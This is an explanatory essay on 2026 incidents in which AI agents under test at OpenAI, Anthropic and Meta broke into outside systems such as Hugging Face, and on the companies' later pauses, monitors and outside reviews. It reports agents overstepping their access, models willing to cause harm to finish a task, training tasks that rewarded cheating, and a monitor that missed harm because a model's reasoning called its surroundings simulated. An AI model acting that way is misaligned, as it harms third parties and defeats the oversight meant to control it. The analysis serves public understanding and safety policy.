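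In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Meta disclosed its own incident in early August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

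### What the companies had said

Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that AI could be among the most "potentially dangerous technologies in human history". Anthropic called its decision to build AI anyway a calculated bet, because it thought powerful AI would come regardless and preferred that safety-focused developers lead. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about the dangers. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a warning about imminent risks.

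OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, defined a "critical" level of dangerous capability. If a model reached that level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Neither company had told the public that AI was an ordinary technology.

### What they had neglected

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer restrictions because they were meant to find out what the models could do. It already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests that went wrong.

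OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such a test. OpenAI therefore already had some of the safeguards it needed, but had built them only for its customers.

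Staff also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. In early July, the security team dealt with a related fault and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that fault did not know how significant the earlier observations were.

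Anthropic made a different mistake. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. An outside partner had built the environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

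A letter from Rep. Casar's office points out that an incident in April went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered an incident from January that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as severe.

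### The effort that missed the tests

Anthropic had begun a large safety effort before any of this came to light. In early April, it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards, and product teams paused most new features.

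In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns a score for success. The company had been producing these tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and kept those out of training until they were fixed.

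This supports the assumption that perceived risk can increase investment. It also suggests that a company can fear AI in general and still underestimate the risk from a particular test. Anthropic's managers saw a danger and moved people and delayed products before any public accident. But they concentrated on the dangers they had in mind, such as attackers stealing a model. Anthropic writes that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

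### What they changed afterwards

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and moved staff to security and alignment.

OpenAI also began to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, this cost continues for as long as the company runs the models.

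The new controls did not prevent another lapse on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a model in training limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to find weaknesses in its defences and then fixed them. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, it described a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It also said it now requires more evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, which slows its releases.

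Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Before outside partners can test an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, they must now agree to check that the environment is isolated, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor the test while it runs.

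On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also said it had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

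Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". However, METR had estimated that month that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then continued at that doubled rate, Anthropic would still advance almost 1.8 times as far in a full year as it would have at the old rate. The delay gives safety staff more time, but it offsets less than a quarter of the extra progress that a year at the faster rate would bring.

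### Why OpenAI paused first

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had swapped roles. Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public, but in August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report.

OpenAI gave more than one reason for its pause. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and its framework required a pause at that level. In September, OpenAI gave the incident more prominence, writing that it had put its commitment to slow or stop "into action" afterward.

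The framework probably helped, because a company that has written down when it will stop has less room to argue about whether a new danger is serious enough. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself and announced in the same month that it would revise it. A voluntary rule works only while the company chooses to follow it, and the company may be least willing to do so when that would hurt its business.

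### Fear of rivals

Anthropic had made a similar promise to pause if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026. The company's stated reason concerned what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

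This fits poorly with the complacency argument. Anthropic withdrew the promise because of its rivals, not because AI had come to seem safe, and Amodei had published his warning only a month earlier. The lapses of the following months also suggest haste, since Anthropic admits it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. On this evidence, competition can weaken safeguards even at a company that expects extreme danger.

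Anthropic's stated reason does not prove its motive, because a company that only wanted to keep earning money could have given the same one. A promise to pause is also only one kind of safeguard. Two months after withdrawing its promise, Anthropic moved 150 engineers to safety-related work, which took time away from its products but did not require it to stop training.

OpenAI now makes the same complaint about rivals. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. It wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind.

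Competition and perceived risk can both affect whether a company adopts a safeguard. Suppose two companies could each spend six weeks on one. A company that does this alone loses $2bn of business to its rival, but if both do it, neither loses business. Each values the added safety at $1bn. Neither will act alone, though both would accept a rule that binds them equally. If an accident frightened them into valuing the added safety at $3bn, each would act without a rule.

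If a reassuring description halves the original value to $0.5bn, the companies have less reason to support the rule. Their own behaviour does not change, because they were not going to act alone anyway. Reassurance would change what a company does alone only if the company had been frightened enough to bear the cost.

Anthropic's delay in November suggests that rivalry does not always prevent a company from acting alone. Amodei said American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase much of a lead. He also said no particular incident had caused the delay. Fear may still have grown over the summer, or Anthropic may have wanted to support his call, in the same essay, for a law to slow the whole industry.

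The delay may also have done Anthropic less financial harm than it appeared to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day. A single day's price cannot show what investors thought of the delay, but there was no sign that they reacted badly to it.

### Alarm at the top and routine below

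A defender of the complacency argument could reply that a company's public warnings are weak evidence of how its staff feel at work. A chief executive may write about catastrophe while the staff who run tests consider them routine. Those staff decide whether to report an odd result or stop a test, so their complacency could weaken safeguards without changing the company's official view.

Some of the evidence fits this. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a longer lapse, in which filters meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Pressure from rivals seems unlikely to explain why that gap lasted eleven months.

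However, people can fail to act on a warning even when they don't feel safe. The OpenAI team that saw an agent reach the internet in May may have been worried but unsure whom to tell. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to report a concern and who can stop a test, which would help if that was the problem. If the team instead considered the event unimportant, the company would also need to change what its staff regard as normal.

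Records of what staff said in May and June could help distinguish between these explanations. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to investigate the attack but limited the review to the events of 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover the earlier weeks, when staff missed the warnings.

Even if staff had become complacent, a reassuring description of AI may not have been the cause. Companies run such tests many thousands of times, and a team that has seen most of them end without incident may stop expecting trouble, just as the Shuttle's engineers grew used to damaged O-rings. The reply therefore makes complacency more plausible but gives little reason to think that calling AI "normal technology" would produce it.

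Anthropic gave one reassuring description of its own incidents. On 30 July it called them closer to operational failures and said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this account because the account relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and had been willing to cause harm in pursuit of a task.

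The milder description does not seem to have led Anthropic to weaken its safeguards. Within a month, the company had paused tests, built monitors and acknowledged that the models' behaviour was part of the problem. But its managers were under public scrutiny and could check their first impression against the records. An official who hears only the first account of an incident is not under that scrutiny and has no records to check the account against.

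### An alarming event or a security failure

People disagreed about whether the attack on Hugging Face was a sign of a new kind of danger. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, described the responses he got when he posted about it on Bluesky. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said that AI has no intentions of its own, or that the agents had merely imitated stories about hackers in their training data.

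Newton called these arguments "invitations to stop thinking about AI". He replied that a company whose data has been stolen will not care much whether the thief was conscious, and that OpenAI can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. His examples show that some readers used dismissive explanations as a reason to ignore the danger. But people who argue with a journalist on social media are not a representative sample, and few of them decide how much to spend on safety.

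Other critics took the attack seriously but rejected the idea that it was mysterious. The writer Venkatesh Rao summarises the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf's view in a newsletter post he produced with the help of AI. She argues that one can judge an attacker's ability only against the defences it faced, and that OpenAI had run persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated environment with too little monitoring. In her view, calling the agents "rogue" can hide the company's mistakes.

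Treating the attack as an ordinary security failure can justify as many safeguards as the alarming reading does. On this view, OpenAI should have isolated its tests, restricted what the agents could reach and monitored what they did, and it can't excuse itself by saying that the science of controlling AI is still young. The company is also easier to hold liable, because a court can compare its conduct with established security practice. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for strengthening the systems around a model would also support such safeguards.

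Rao accepts that interpreting the incidents as security failures leads to good precautions, but he warns against treating the success of those precautions as proof that nothing new happened. The agents had also divided up work and passed on discoveries, which he thinks a list of ordinary security faults leaves out. He is equally critical of people who described the agents as a civilisation.

How the incidents are described could therefore affect which safeguards a company adopts. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which supports seeing them as security failures. But it found that one of its new monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated and the monitor treated the harm as unreal. A company that fixed only its networks would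 have no reason to train models to behave better when a network fails.

### Who checks the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both invited outsiders to examine them, but the companies have set many of the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their review of part of its August risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they saw only the company's internal version of the report, so they could not check it against the underlying records.

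METR had much more access, including interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of internal data, when it studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

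Competition thus limits both pauses and outside scrutiny. A company may have good reason to hide research that would help a rival, but it could use the same power to hide its neglect of a safeguard. METR has secured wider access for its investigation of Anthropic's incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended only if both sides agree.

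METR and Redwood reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches. Outside evaluators can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have stopped noticing, but this reduces the danger only if the company then fixes them.

### Firms that use AI

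Far more firms use AI than build it, and the users' mistakes can matter too. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests that one outside partner had built, and Meta also attributed its incident to a testing company's configuration error. Developers can supply safeguards with a model, but they depend on other firms to use it carefully.

If these firms behaved like the planner in the first section's model, those that saw more danger would spend more on oversight, such as staff who check an AI system's decisions. Surveys can compare perceived danger with spending, but a correlation would not show which came first. Suppose two insurers use the same AI system, and it makes 100 serious mistakes a year at each. One checks half the decisions and finds about 50 mistakes, while the other checks a twentieth and finds about five. The first insurer will probably report more worry and more spending,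 even though its spending caused the worry.

Surveying the same firms every year could show whether worry rises before spending does. The survey would also need to record staff, hours or money, because a manager can truthfully report an oversight policy that nobody has time to follow. Lee and colleagues' survey of American managers could not measure actual spending because it used hypothetical budgets.

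Firms that buy AI may also rely on the developer's safeguards and check less themselves. This would be risk compensation if the safeguards work, and complacency if the firm overestimates them. OpenAI's tests suggest that the protections around its public products can make a large difference, so customers have some reason to check less. But a customer that removes those protections to test or adapt a model no longer has that reason, and needs to put other protections in place before it starts.
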